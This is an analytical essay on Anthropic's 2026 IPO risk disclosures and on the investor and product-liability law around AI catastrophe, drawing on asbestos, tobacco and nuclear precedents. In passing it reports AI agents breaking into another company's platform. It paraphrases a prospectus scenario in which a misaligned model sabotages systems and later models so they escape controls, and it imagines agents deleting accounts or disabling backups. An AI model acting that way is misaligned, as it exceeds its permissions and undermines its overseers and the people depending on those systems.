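These price movements are almost no evidence of how investors reacted to the extinction warning. Reuters reported the wording on 28 September and Anthropic published it on 26 October, so investors knew about it well before anyone set a price. The price rose by 68% between the low of $73.85 and 4 December while the risk factors stayed the same, so something else moved it. AiSeek mentions a wider fall in technology shares before the rebound, and a debate about Anthropic's growth and spending.

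Some buyers would not have acted on the warning even if they believed it. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy the shares whatever their managers think about superintelligence. An ordinary investor who refuses to buy does not reduce the danger, because someone else will buy the shares instead, and she misses any profit.

### Can a share price reflect extinction?

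Suppose investors can buy a share in an AI developer that will be worth $120 in a year if nothing goes wrong, or a share in a grocer that will be worth $60. For simplicity, assume they ignore interest and pay the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The table shows how a 10% chance of disaster affects both prices, for two different disasters.

| Disaster with a 10% chance | Developer | Grocer | Developer's price divided by grocer's |
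|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $60 | 2 |
| Extinction | $108 | $54 | 2 |
| A disaster that bankrupts only the developer | $108 | $60 | 1.8 |

Human extinction would make shares in an AI developer and a grocer worthless, so the risk of it lowers both prices by the same proportion. An investor who believes that risk is real therefore has no reason to sell her shares in the developer and buy shares in the grocer. She would have a reason if she expected a disaster that would bankrupt the developer but not the grocer.

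The share price might not even fall from $120 to $108, because an investor who keeps her $120 in the bank will also have nothing if everyone dies. If everyone survives, she has $120 either way, so she may as well pay the full $120 for the share. Extinction risk lowers prices only if it makes people want to spend their money now. They would then save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Any effect of fearing extinction would therefore be spread across the economy and hard to detect in one company's share price.

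Belief in the danger can even raise a developer's price, because anyone who thinks AI could end humanity must also think it will be extremely capable, and capable products usually sell well. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI is ordinary software and the developer will be worth $120. A believer thinks there is a 25% chance that AI kills everyone and a 75% chance that it makes the developer worth $300. The believer expects an average value of $225 and will outbid the sceptic, despite taking the warning seriously.

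Smaller disasters, by contrast, should affect Anthropic's share price. A regulator could order the company to withdraw a model, or a court could make it pay for a cyberattack. But the discount for these risks is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the price without it. A price of $140 is consistent with a share worth $200 if all goes well and a 30% chance of ruin, or with one worth about $156 and a 10% chance. The best way to tell these apart is to watch how the price reacts when a specific danger becomes news. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply on the day it disclosed a serious accident, and the rest of the market did not, investors would be treating accidents as a real cost. There have been few such days to study, because the shares did not trade on a public exchange until 19 November.

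### What investors could sue over

Section 11 of the Securities Act applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect on 18 November 2026. It makes the company liable for material misstatements and omissions, even if they were honest mistakes. Directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that ran the sale can also be liable unless they prove that they investigated with reasonable care. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which led the offering, therefore had their own reasons to want the statement to include a long list of risks.

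Investors can recover only what they lost below the $83 offer price. Someone who paid $111.50 in the first minutes of trading and sold at $81.91 on 24 November lost $29.59 a share but could claim at most $1.09. If every share in the public offering had been sold at $81.91, the claims would have totalled about $1.2 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something other than the misleading statement, such as the wider fall in technology shares, had caused the loss. Anyone who bought at $83 and still holds the shares at $123.93 has a profit and nothing to claim. No investor appears to have sued over the offering by early December.

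Section 11 could cost Anthropic at most the $93.5 billion that it and the selling shareholders received from the public, about 267 times what Alphabet paid to settle. Section 11 does not protect the seven technology companies, because Anthropic did not register the shares it sold them. They would have to show deliberate or reckless deception under the general anti-fraud rule. Other buyers may lose the protection over time. In a 2023 case about the messaging company Slack, the Supreme Court held that Section 11 plaintiffs must trace their shares to the registration statement they challenge. Once staff and early backers sell shares from outside the offering, later buyers may be unable to prove that their shares came from it.

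Anthropic's warnings give it some legal protection. It can rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine to defend its forecasts. Investors also can't sue over a fact they knew when they bought, and by November few of them can have missed Hubinger's views. Before the filing, The State of AI had suggested that a prospectus which played down the danger might contradict what staff were saying. Anthropic removed much of that contradiction by acknowledging the concern inside the company. Its protection will probably improve, because a listed company's later annual and quarterly reports can qualify for the statutory safe harbour, which the prospectus could not. If Anthropic repeats the prospectus's statement about safeguards in next year's reports, that statement may be better protected.

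Warnings about future risks don't protect a company that has hidden existing facts. The table lists five subjects on which Anthropic made a statement and gives, for each, a hypothetical fact that would help an investor if it was true on 18 November and Anthropic had left it out.

| What Anthropic told investors | Hidden fact that would help an investor |
|---|---|
| Its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures | A model already on sale lacked safeguards that Anthropic's own policy required |
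| Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Its safety team had already stopped trusting the main tests |
| Bad actors "have already" used AI in high-profile cyberattacks | Criminals had used Claude in a major attack that Anthropic had kept quiet |
| Insurers might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe | Anthropic's insurer had already refused to cover one |
| It believes that frontier developers must invest in safety | Its managers had secretly decided to cut safety research |

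The sentence about measuring alignment is probably the riskiest for Anthropic. It describes a problem as a possibility, when an employee with dated test results could show that it had already happened. The September draft was safer because it described the limitation in the present tense, and it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a weakness it has admitted. Anthropic's statement about investing in safety would be hard to attack because it is an opinion about what the industry should do. An investor would have to meet the Omnicare test, which came from a Section 11 case.

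Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence would be of limited help to an investor suing the company. The investor could argue that it contradicts Anthropic's warning that safeguards merely *might* fall behind, but both Hubinger and the warning were referring to systems that did not yet exist. The investor would need evidence about the models Anthropic was running in November. An accident in December would not be enough unless it revealed something that was already true when the registration statement took effect.

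Victims who own no shares can still quote the prospectus in a negligence case. The passage about models doing safety research is useful to them because it describes how the harm would happen. A misaligned model would introduce a weakness into company systems or later models, which would then operate outside the controls Anthropic intended. If this harmed a hospital, Anthropic could not easily call the accident unforeseeable. Its lawyers would reply that a 93-page list of risks contains nearly every possible accident. That reply is weaker against this passage than against the general sentence about humanity, because the passage describes a specific mechanism that Anthropic's own engineers evidently understood.

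### Who can enforce the mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to consider more than profit. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As written, this duty covers almost everyone a catastrophe would harm.

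Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%.

Going public therefore made the mission much easier to enforce, at least for wealthy investors. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May funding round, a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. The threshold is now $2 million, or about 16,140 shares at $123.93 each. A pension fund or a rich campaigner could afford that, and smaller shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

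Winning would be much harder. Courts treat the duty as met if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. Suppose the directors release a risky model after reading the safety report, because they think a less careful rival would otherwise lead the market. Many sensible people would disagree, but Anthropic already makes this argument in its published policy, and a judge would be unlikely to call it irrational. A shareholder would have a better case if the directors had never asked for the safety report.

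The charter protects directors who want to be careful, but it does little to force Anthropic to slow down. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for six months and its shares fell, investors would have trouble arguing that the board had betrayed them, because Anthropic had told them on the first page of the prospectus that the board must weigh other interests.

Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. If those directors neglected safety, the trustees could replace them without going to court, a stronger power than any shareholder has. But the trustees decide when to use that power. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

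The founders also hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though not on the trust's directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned its structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers. An investor who reads the risk factors and wants Anthropic to take fewer risks can sell her shares or write to the board.

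### SpaceX and OpenAI

Musk's SpaceX went public in June 2026. Its risk factors took up about 38 pages, or 14% of the main body of its prospectus, which Reuters put at 277 pages. That is half of Anthropic's proportion. Musk has warned of human extinction for longer than almost any other executive, but Reuters wrote in September that few companies, if any, had given investors such a warning. This suggests that anything the SpaceX prospectus said about AI was milder than what Musk has said in interviews.

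Page counts are a poor measure of honesty. AI is only part of SpaceX's business, which also includes launching rockets and selling internet access. Anthropic's 93 pages include its dispute with the Pentagon, opposition to data centres and its reliance on a few large customers, one of which is SpaceX. It would be fairer to compare two companies that both mainly sell AI models.

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft filing for its own share offering, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor guide, and Stan reports that it plans to list in 2027. Before the filings, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers for both companies would handle what it called "a doozy of a risk factor". OpenAI's lawyers can now copy Anthropic's warning. If they do, it will start to become standard wording, and investors will learn less from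 it. If OpenAI leaves it out, an investor could ask why Anthropic thought the danger material and OpenAI did not, given that Altman signed the 2023 statement.

Like any company that files confidentially, OpenAI must also publish every draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting its offering to investors. It submitted its first draft before its agents broke into another company's platform in July, so anyone will be able to compare the drafts and see which dangers its lawyers described before the break-in and which they added afterwards.

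## Asbestos and cigarettes: the duty to warn

The 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus warned people who might buy its shares. A company also has to warn the people who use its product. If a seller knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately tell those at risk, an injured user can sue it for failure to warn. American courts worked out many of the rules in asbestos lawsuits, and cigarette lawsuits later tested how far a warning protects the seller. These rules apply only partly to AI, because the asbestos and cigarette industries spent decades hiding or denying the danger, whereas AI developers regularly talk about theirs.

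### Borel and the knowledge of an expert

Clarence Borel started work as an insulation installer in 1936, mostly in Texas, and was exposed to asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, for 33 years. At the end of a day he blew the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates thought it dissolved when it reached the lungs. In January 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs. A year later surgeons removed his right lung because of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Borel sued eleven manufacturers but died before the trial, and his widow took over the case.

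In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit became the first appeals court to uphold a damages judgment against makers of asbestos products. The jury had set the damages at $79,436.24. Four manufacturers had already settled and the judge had cleared a fifth, which left six to pay the remaining $58,534.04.

The six manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. The court replied that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert. It must keep up with the science, and courts presume that it knows the findings. One witness testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935. A manufacturer must also test its own product, and test it more thoroughly when the danger is greater. None of the six had ever tested how its products affected insulation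 workers.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers who fear liability will avoid investigating risks. The rule in Borel partly addresses this by holding a company responsible for what a reasonable search would have found, even if the company didn't look. But ignorance can still save a company money, because juries are harsher on companies that provably knew.

A plaintiff has to prove four things.

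| Element | What it requires | Evidence in Borel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The seller knew of the danger or should have known | Medical articles from before 1935 |
| Inadequate warning | The seller did not tell users how serious the danger was | No warning at all until 1964, then a mild one |
| Causation | The product caused the injury, and a proper warning would have prevented it | Borel's testimony that he "would have gotten out of it" |
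| Injury | The plaintiff suffered actual harm | Asbestosis and mesothelioma |

Causation can be the hardest of these. Nobody could tell whose fibres had scarred Borel's lungs, so the court held each manufacturer liable for all the damages unless it could show which part of the harm was its own. Victims of a cyberattack by AI agents from several developers would need a similar rule. It is also hard to prove what someone would have done if warned. New Jersey courts presume that a worker would have followed an adequate warning, but the company may try to prove otherwise.

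### Three defences

A company can argue that it had no duty to warn because the danger was obvious, just as a knife maker doesn't have to tell anyone that knives cut. The asbestos manufacturers tried this argument, though it was hard to reconcile with their claim that they themselves could not have foreseen the danger. The Fifth Circuit called the argument disingenuous. Borel knew that the dust was unpleasant, but not that it could kill him.

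A company can also argue that the user assumed the risk. For this defense to succeed, the user must have known of the danger, understood how bad it was and freely chosen to face it. The court added that the choice must have been unreasonable. In an earlier case, a man kept driving his new car after a mechanic told him that its steering and suspension would kill him. He was still entitled to have a jury decide whether he had a real alternative. An insulation worker who needs his wages may have less choice than that driver had.

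The simplest defence is that the company gave a warning. Johns-Manville, the best known of the six, put labels on its packages in 1964, and two others followed in 1966. The labels stated that inhaling too much asbestos over long periods "may be harmful" and advised users to avoid breathing the dust. The court called this advice "black humor", because insulation workers had no way to follow it. The labels did not mention cancer or death. Telling the contractor who bought the insulation was not enough either, because a manufacturer had to give a warning that was reasonably likely to reach the workers.

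By these standards, a prospectus is a poor warning to an AI company's customers, few of whom will read it. A line under a chat window saying that the model can make mistakes reaches them, but it conveys little of the danger of a major cyberattack, just as "may be harmful" in asbestos warnings conveyed little of the danger of mesothelioma.

A small probability does not excuse failing to warn either. The Fifth Circuit relied on a case about a polio vaccine that gave polio to roughly one person in a million. The vaccine was plainly worth selling, but the maker still had to disclose the risk so that people could decide for themselves. If a one-in-a-million chance of paralysis requires a warning, an AI developer whose senior staff put the odds of disaster at 10% can hardly argue that the risk is too small to mention.

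### Letters that proved what the companies knew

Even after Borel, workers often lost. In the 1970s the South Carolina lawyer Ronald Motley kept facing juries who believed the companies had only recently learned of the danger. In 1978, according to a Reuters investigation in Claims Journal, he went through files in a Newark courthouse and found a list of exhibits from another case. The list led him to the papers of Sumner Simpson, a former president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan.

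In 1935 Simpson told Johns-Manville's secretary, Vandiver Brown, "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown agreed that asbestosis should receive "the minimum of publicity". The editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* had already written to Simpson, noting that he had asked her, "for certain obvious reasons", not to publish articles about the disease. The minutes of a 1933 meeting between Johns-Manville and Simpson's company recorded a "past policy of keeping this matter confidential".

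The letters mattered most for punitive damages. James Fischer had handled asbestos in New Jersey from 1938 and fell ill in 1977. A jury awarded him and his wife $91,000 in compensation, and added $300,000 to punish Johns-Manville and another supplier. More than three-quarters of the money therefore depended on what the companies had known and hidden. The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the award in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp.* (1986).

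The court gave an economic reason for punishing concealment. Suppose two manufacturers will each eventually pay $10 in compensation for every unit they sell, but only one knows it. That manufacturer can add $10 to its price now and keep selling, while the other takes the whole loss when the claims arrive. If both paid only compensation, the manufacturer that knew and said nothing would end up better off than the one that did not know.

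In 1982, New Jersey's highest court had gone further still, ruling that asbestos companies sued under strict liability could not argue that science had been unable to discover the danger when they sold the product, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1983). The court later confined that rule largely to asbestos. If the rule had spread to other products, it would have mattered a great deal for AI, where developers say openly that they don't fully understand what they are building.

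A lawyer today would struggle to repeat Motley's discovery. Claims Journal reports that since 2000 the federal rules have told parties not to file most pre-trial evidence with the court, and that judges routinely agree to keep such evidence confidential. Judges had sealed information about public health and safety in about half of 115 very large groups of lawsuits over the 20 years before the article. If companies can keep their internal documents secret even after someone sues, their public admissions become more useful to the next plaintiff.

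### What asbestos cost, and who received the money

By August 1982 Johns-Manville faced about 16,000 lawsuits and expected many thousands more. According to Quimbee's case summary *In re Johns-Manville Corp.*, the company calculated that it needed to set aside $1.9 billion, but doing so would have allowed lenders to demand early repayment of $450 million. It filed for bankruptcy instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Manville pulling out of the asbestos quagmire* calls it the largest American industrial company to have done so by then.

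The company was still thriving, and some creditors and victims' lawyers called the bankruptcy filing an abuse. The judge disagreed in a ruling that appears in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2016). He wrote that the law did not require a company to be insolvent to file, and that liquidating this one would leave nothing for people who had not yet fallen ill. Insurers had largely denied that their policies covered the claims.

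Johns-Manville left bankruptcy in 1988 after transferring its asbestos liabilities to a trust for victims. It promised the trust more than $2.5 billion over 26 years, plus 24 million new shares and up to a fifth of its net earnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Claims soon exceeded the trust's money. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported that claimants were receiving 5 cents on the dollar. By 2026, according to the law firm Motley Rice, the trust had paid over $5 billion to more than one million people.

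The industry-wide figures come from *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) and *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People who had filed claims by the end of 2002 | About 730,000 | Carroll and colleagues |
| Cost to businesses and insurers by then | Over $70 billion | Carroll and colleagues |
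| Share that reached claimants | 42% | Carroll and colleagues |
| Share that went on defence costs | 31% | Carroll and colleagues |
| Share that went on claimants' lawyers and related costs | 27% | Carroll and colleagues |
| Companies bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos | About 100 | GAO |
| Payments by victims' trusts, 1988–2010 | $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims | GAO |

Claimants received about $29 billion by the end of 2002, an average of roughly $40,000 each. Their illnesses varied widely in severity. Mesothelioma is usually fatal, but 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and Carroll and colleagues say many of those claimants could still carry out their daily activities.

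They also doubt that the lawsuits deterred much by then. As the obvious defendants went bankrupt, lawyers sued at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, some only distantly connected with asbestos. Executives who expect to be sued whatever they do have little reason to become more careful. Delay also weakens deterrence, because asbestosis can take 10 to 40 years to appear, and by then the managers responsible have usually retired or died.

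But the delay also helped victims collect compensation, because they fell ill over several decades and a reorganised company could pay some of them out of future profits. Insurers are still paying. AM Best, which rates insurance companies, reported in December 2025 that they had spent about $13 billion on asbestos and environmental claims since 2020. A sudden catastrophe caused by AI would bring all the claims at once, and the developer might have no business left to pay them from.

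American use of asbestos peaked in 1973, the year of the Borel ruling, and fell over the next three decades. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the federal government had begun regulating workplace asbestos at about the same time. Johns-Manville faced large punitive awards, which its insurance did not cover, but it recovered and Berkshire Hathaway later bought it (Harrigan, 2016, *Johns Manville's Asbestos Woes Lead to a Turnaround*).

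### The cigarette label as a shield

In January 1954, cigarette companies publicly denied the danger in a "Frank Statement" published in more than 400 newspapers, saying they did not believe their products were injurious to health. Ten years later, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress then required a mild warning on every packet from January 1966, and a 1969 law replaced it with the blunter statement that smoking "is dangerous to your health".

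In return, the 1969 law protected the companies by barring states from imposing their own requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. Congress wanted to inform smokers, but it also wanted to protect commerce from differing state rules. Companies could then argue that a jury would be imposing a state requirement if it found their warnings too weak.

Rose Cipollone, who began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury found that Liggett had failed to warn her adequately before 1966 and had broken promises in its advertising. The jury also found that she had knowingly faced the danger and bore 80% of the responsibility, so her estate received nothing. Her husband won $400,000 for the broken promises, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues.

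In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the 1969 law barred some of the family's claims but not others.

| Claim about the companies' conduct after 1969 | Did federal law bar it? |
|---|---|
| Their advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | Yes |
| Their advertising played down the danger and so undid the effect of the label | Yes |
| They broke an express promise to customers | No |
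| They lied about important facts, or hid them where the law required disclosure outside advertising | No |
| They conspired to mislead the public | No |

A divided Court found that the label protected the companies from claims that they had warned too little, but not from claims that they had deceived people. A duty to print a stronger warning is about smoking and health, while the duty not to lie applies to every seller.

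Deceit is harder to prove, and the jury had already rejected the Cipollones' claims of fraud and conspiracy. The family dropped the case later in 1992. After almost four decades of lawsuits, the industry had not paid damages to any smoker. If Congress required a short warning on AI products and barred the states from demanding more, developers would have much the same protection.

The warning label helped smokers less. Total American cigarette sales did not peak until 1981, although consumption per adult had begun to fall well before then.

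### Liggett breaks ranks

On 20 March 1997 Liggett became the first cigarette company to admit that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. It also acknowledged that the industry had aimed some of its marketing at minors. Vice President Gore said Liggett had acknowledged "what we have all known for years" (*Statement of Vice President Gore*, 1997).

Liggett made the admission as part of a deal with 22 states that were suing the industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Frontline's *1997*, a page from the American public television programme, reports that Liggett's owner, Bennett LeBow, was worried about the company's future and desperate to settle. The states wanted the admission and Liggett's confidential documents, while LeBow wanted an end to all the lawsuits, including those by individual smokers.

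The agreement cost Liggett little money. It agreed to pay the states a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* put those profits at about $8 million in the previous year, which would mean $2 million a year for the states, and Liggett's market share at under 2%. Liggett also promised to label its packets with a warning that smoking is addictive. The states' main gain was help against Liggett's larger rivals. The terms listed in The New York Times' *Cigarette Maker Admits That Smoking Can Cause Cancer* (1997) required Liggett to hand over documents and let its employees testify. Arizona's attorney general said "Liggett is turning state's evidence," according to The Irish Times' *Tobacco group breaks ranks*.

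The rules of evidence made that help important, because the hearsay exemption let plaintiffs use Liggett's statements only against Liggett. They couldn't prove that Philip Morris's cigarettes cause cancer by reading Liggett's press release to a jury. LeBow had to testify in person, which he did that July in a case that flight attendants had brought over smoke in aircraft cabins. According to a paper from the Clinton White House's Domestic Policy Council, no tobacco executive had ever given such testimony, and the other companies were still disputing the facts. Likewise, an Anthropic employee's remark about the whole AI industry is easy to use against Anthropic, but a plaintiff suing Google would probably need the employee to testify.

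Investors distinguished between Liggett, which confessed, and the companies it exposed. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* finds that Liggett's settlements in 1996 and 1997 eventually destroyed a great deal of shareholder value in the industry but produced impressive returns for shareholders in LeBow's company. The smallest company in an industry has the least to lose by talking, and the first to talk can get cheap terms while the others bear most of the cost, so an industry's silence is vulnerable to this kind of defection.

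In 2000, three years after Liggett's admission, a Florida jury awarded smokers $145 billion in punitive damages against the industry, including $790 million against Liggett. The jury evidently still held the company responsible for its conduct in the decades before the admission, though Florida's courts later threw out the whole award.

### The settlement and the racketeering judgment

In November 1998 the largest cigarette companies reached a master settlement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group. The other four states had already settled separately. CNN Money's *Tobacco a done deal* (1998) reports that Liggett joined too. The terms let it keep roughly its existing market share without contributing to the payments. Other small companies that signed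 early got similar treatment, so Liggett's terms were not purely a reward for candour.

Smokers paid much of the cost of the settlement. The leading companies raised prices by 45 cents a packet on the day it was reached, and cigarette sales fell by about 10% in 1999. No admission seems to have had as large an effect. Higher prices deter smokers whether or not they believe the companies, and most smokers learned nothing new from Liggett's confession.

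In October 1999 Philip Morris, the market leader, changed its public position and acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. By then the admission did it little harm, because its internal documents were already public and it had settled with the states. Its shares lost more than half their value that year, but a Florida jury's verdict against the industry in July and the federal government's lawsuit in September are much likelier reasons than the admission. The economist Jeremy Siegel calculated that Philip Morris was still the best-performing company from the original S&P 500 between 1957 and 2003, returning almost 20% a year.

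In the federal case, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the major cigarette companies had broken the racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about smoking. Philip Morris's acknowledgement of one fact did not clear it of misleading people about others, including "light" cigarettes and second-hand smoke. Kessler entered judgment against every cigarette manufacturer in the case except Liggett.

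The government had wanted $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court had ruled that the racketeering law allowed only orders to prevent future violations. Kessler therefore banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the harm that smoking does. After years of argument over the wording, these admissions began to appear in newspapers and on television in late 2017, more than eleven years after the order.

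### What changes when a company admits the danger

Most of the punishment in these two industries was for concealment. The punitive damages in Fischer depended on hidden knowledge, the Cipollone ruling left smokers with little to sue over except deception and broken promises, and the racketeering judgment was entirely about lies. Meta's loss in New Mexico was also based on lies. But silence was enough for Borel to win compensation, even though the jury found no gross negligence. Carroll and colleagues' $70 billion figure also covers many companies that had hidden nothing.

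An AI developer that speaks openly about catastrophic risk is in a better position than Johns-Manville or Philip Morris was, because a plaintiff can't easily accuse it of hiding the general danger. It can also argue, without contradicting itself, that both it and the customer knew of the danger and that the customer chose to go ahead. Cigarette companies couldn't argue this consistently, because they told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer while telling juries that everyone knew it was dangerous.

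General talk about danger supports only a weak assumption-of-risk defence, though, because a user has to understand the nature and extent of a risk to assume it. Someone who has heard Altman or Amodei discuss the end of the world has not learned that the agent on her laptop may delete her accounts or break into her employer's server. Borel, too, had a vague idea that he was breathing something bad. A company that wants protection from its customers' claims must describe the particular danger to them before it hurts them, and preferably say what they can do about it.

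A developer can also be open about a large danger while concealing a smaller one. Suppose it publishes essays about extinction but hides a test in which its current model disabled a customer's backups. The customer could sue over the hidden test, and the essays would be no defence. They might even weaken the developer's case, since a jury could conclude that it understood the danger unusually well. Candour does not rule out punitive damages altogether either. New Jersey's test covers anyone who acts with "reckless indifference" to harm that they know is highly probable, and a developer could do so even after disclosing the danger publicly.

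### People who never chose the risk

According to the Fifth Circuit, users should be warned because they have a right to decide whether to expose themselves to the danger. This makes sense for a smoker or a person taking a vaccine, but a bystander injured by someone else's use of a product has no such decision to make.

Suppose a company can save $100,000 a year by using an AI agent. The agent's mistakes will cost the company an average of $10,000 a year and cost hospitals, banks and other outsiders $200,000. Even after reading an honest warning, the company still gains $90,000 by using the agent, while society as a whole loses $110,000. A warning can't correct this, because the company that reads it bears little of the harm.

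California's Supreme Court held in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that bystanders could sue a manufacturer under strict product liability, after a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft swerved into another vehicle. The court suggested that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product or choose another. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), it ruled that companies using asbestos had a duty to prevent workers from carrying the fibres home on their clothes. But it limited the duty to members of the worker's household, partly because the number of possible plaintiffs would otherwise have been enormous. A court facing claims from everyone an AI system had harmed might also want to limit who could sue.

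A warning to the user does not show that a bystander accepted the risk, so the developer cannot use that defence against her. But the warning can defeat a claim based only on failure to warn, because the developer did warn the person who was in a position to act. The bystander then has to argue that the developer was careless or that the product was defective, unless strict liability for dangerous activities applies, in which case she needs to prove neither. The developer may reply that its customer ignored clear instructions and is to blame. A detailed warning supports that reply, but it also helps the bystander by showing that the developer foresaw what might happen.

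The flight attendants for whom LeBow testified were bystanders of this kind. They had not smoked the cigarettes, and warning labels on passengers' packets could not have protected them from the smoke. The companies settled in October 1997 by agreeing to pay $300 million for medical research. The attendants received no direct compensation but kept the right to sue individually. They still had to prove that smoke in the cabin had made them ill.

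States fared much better. The companies could not easily argue that a state had chosen to smoke despite the warnings, the argument that had left Rose Cipollone's estate with nothing. The states' claims for medical costs led to the largest payments in the history of tobacco litigation, but the companies settled with the states before any jury reached a verdict, and Iowa's Supreme Court rejected most of that state's claims in 1998 because its losses were too indirect. Several federal appeals courts dismissed similar lawsuits by union health funds because the funds had lost money only as a result of smokers' illnesses. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's systems, the hospital would not face that objection because the harm to it would be direct, but its insurer might, as might a city that had to treat the hospital's patients elsewhere.

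## Nuclear power and genetic engineering: hazards announced in advance

The asbestos and cigarette companies paid most heavily for hiding what they knew. Before any private company had built a nuclear power plant, the US government published an estimate of how many people an accident at one could kill. In 1974 a group of biologists warned that their own new technique might create dangerous organisms. The nuclear companies ended up with a limit on what they would owe after an accident. The biologists became subject to rules, and they could lose their funding if they broke them.

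### The 1957 accident study

In 1957 a congressional committee considering a bill on who would pay for a nuclear accident asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how bad one could be. The AEC responded with a report known as WASH-740, which described a scenario in which a fairly small reactor lost its cooling water, and its emergency cooling and containment building then both failed. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, such an accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

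Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC got its probability by polling experts. The experts put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". AI executives tend to do the reverse, giving a probability and leaving the damage vague.

Opponents of nuclear power quoted the report for years. Time magazine thought its example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. A later head of the AEC called the report an "albatross around our necks".

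In 1964 the same committee asked for an update. Because reactors had grown, the figures rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. One contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another method gave odds as low as one in ten thousand trillion. The AEC's own staff thought the estimates useless. The AEC, whose candour in 1957 had given its critics their best material, did not publish the update.

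### Companies refuse to build without protection

Insurers also took the danger seriously. According to a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, no single company could cover a reactor, so insurers formed three pools in 1956. Together, the pools could offer $60 million of liability cover, less than 1% of the damage estimated in WASH-740.

A vice president of General Electric told Congress that he would recommend halting work on the Dresden power station in Illinois unless a suitable law passed that session. Westinghouse also told Congress that it could not go ahead with a test reactor without financial protection. The AEC's accident study frightened the public, but it also helped the industry ask for help. Power companies cited its estimate to explain why insurance cost so much, according to an EBSCO research guide.

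These companies had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since they were threatening to withdraw in order to get protection from liability. Congress never tested whether they meant it. Still, General Electric, which had already started work on Dresden, and Westinghouse told Congress that they would go further only if they were protected, whereas today's AI developers have carried on without any cap on their liability. One likely reason is that a reactor owner expected to pay for an accident whether or not it had been careless, while an AI developer can hope that a plaintiff will fail to prove negligence.

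### Layers of cover

The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, required reactor owners to buy $60 million of private insurance and committed the government to add $500 million. It capped total liability to victims at the combined $560 million, 8% of the property damage that the Atomic Energy Commission had just estimated.

In 1975 Congress added a layer of cover between private insurance and the taxpayer. If an accident used up the private insurance, every owner of a large reactor would have to contribute, including those whose reactors had no problems. The table shows how the cover for one accident at a large reactor has changed. The 2025 figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

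| Source of money | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| All reactor owners, after the accident | None | $315 million (63 reactors at $5 million) | $15.8 billion (95 reactors at $165.9 million) |
| Federal government | $500 million | $105 million | None |
| Total, which is also the cap | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

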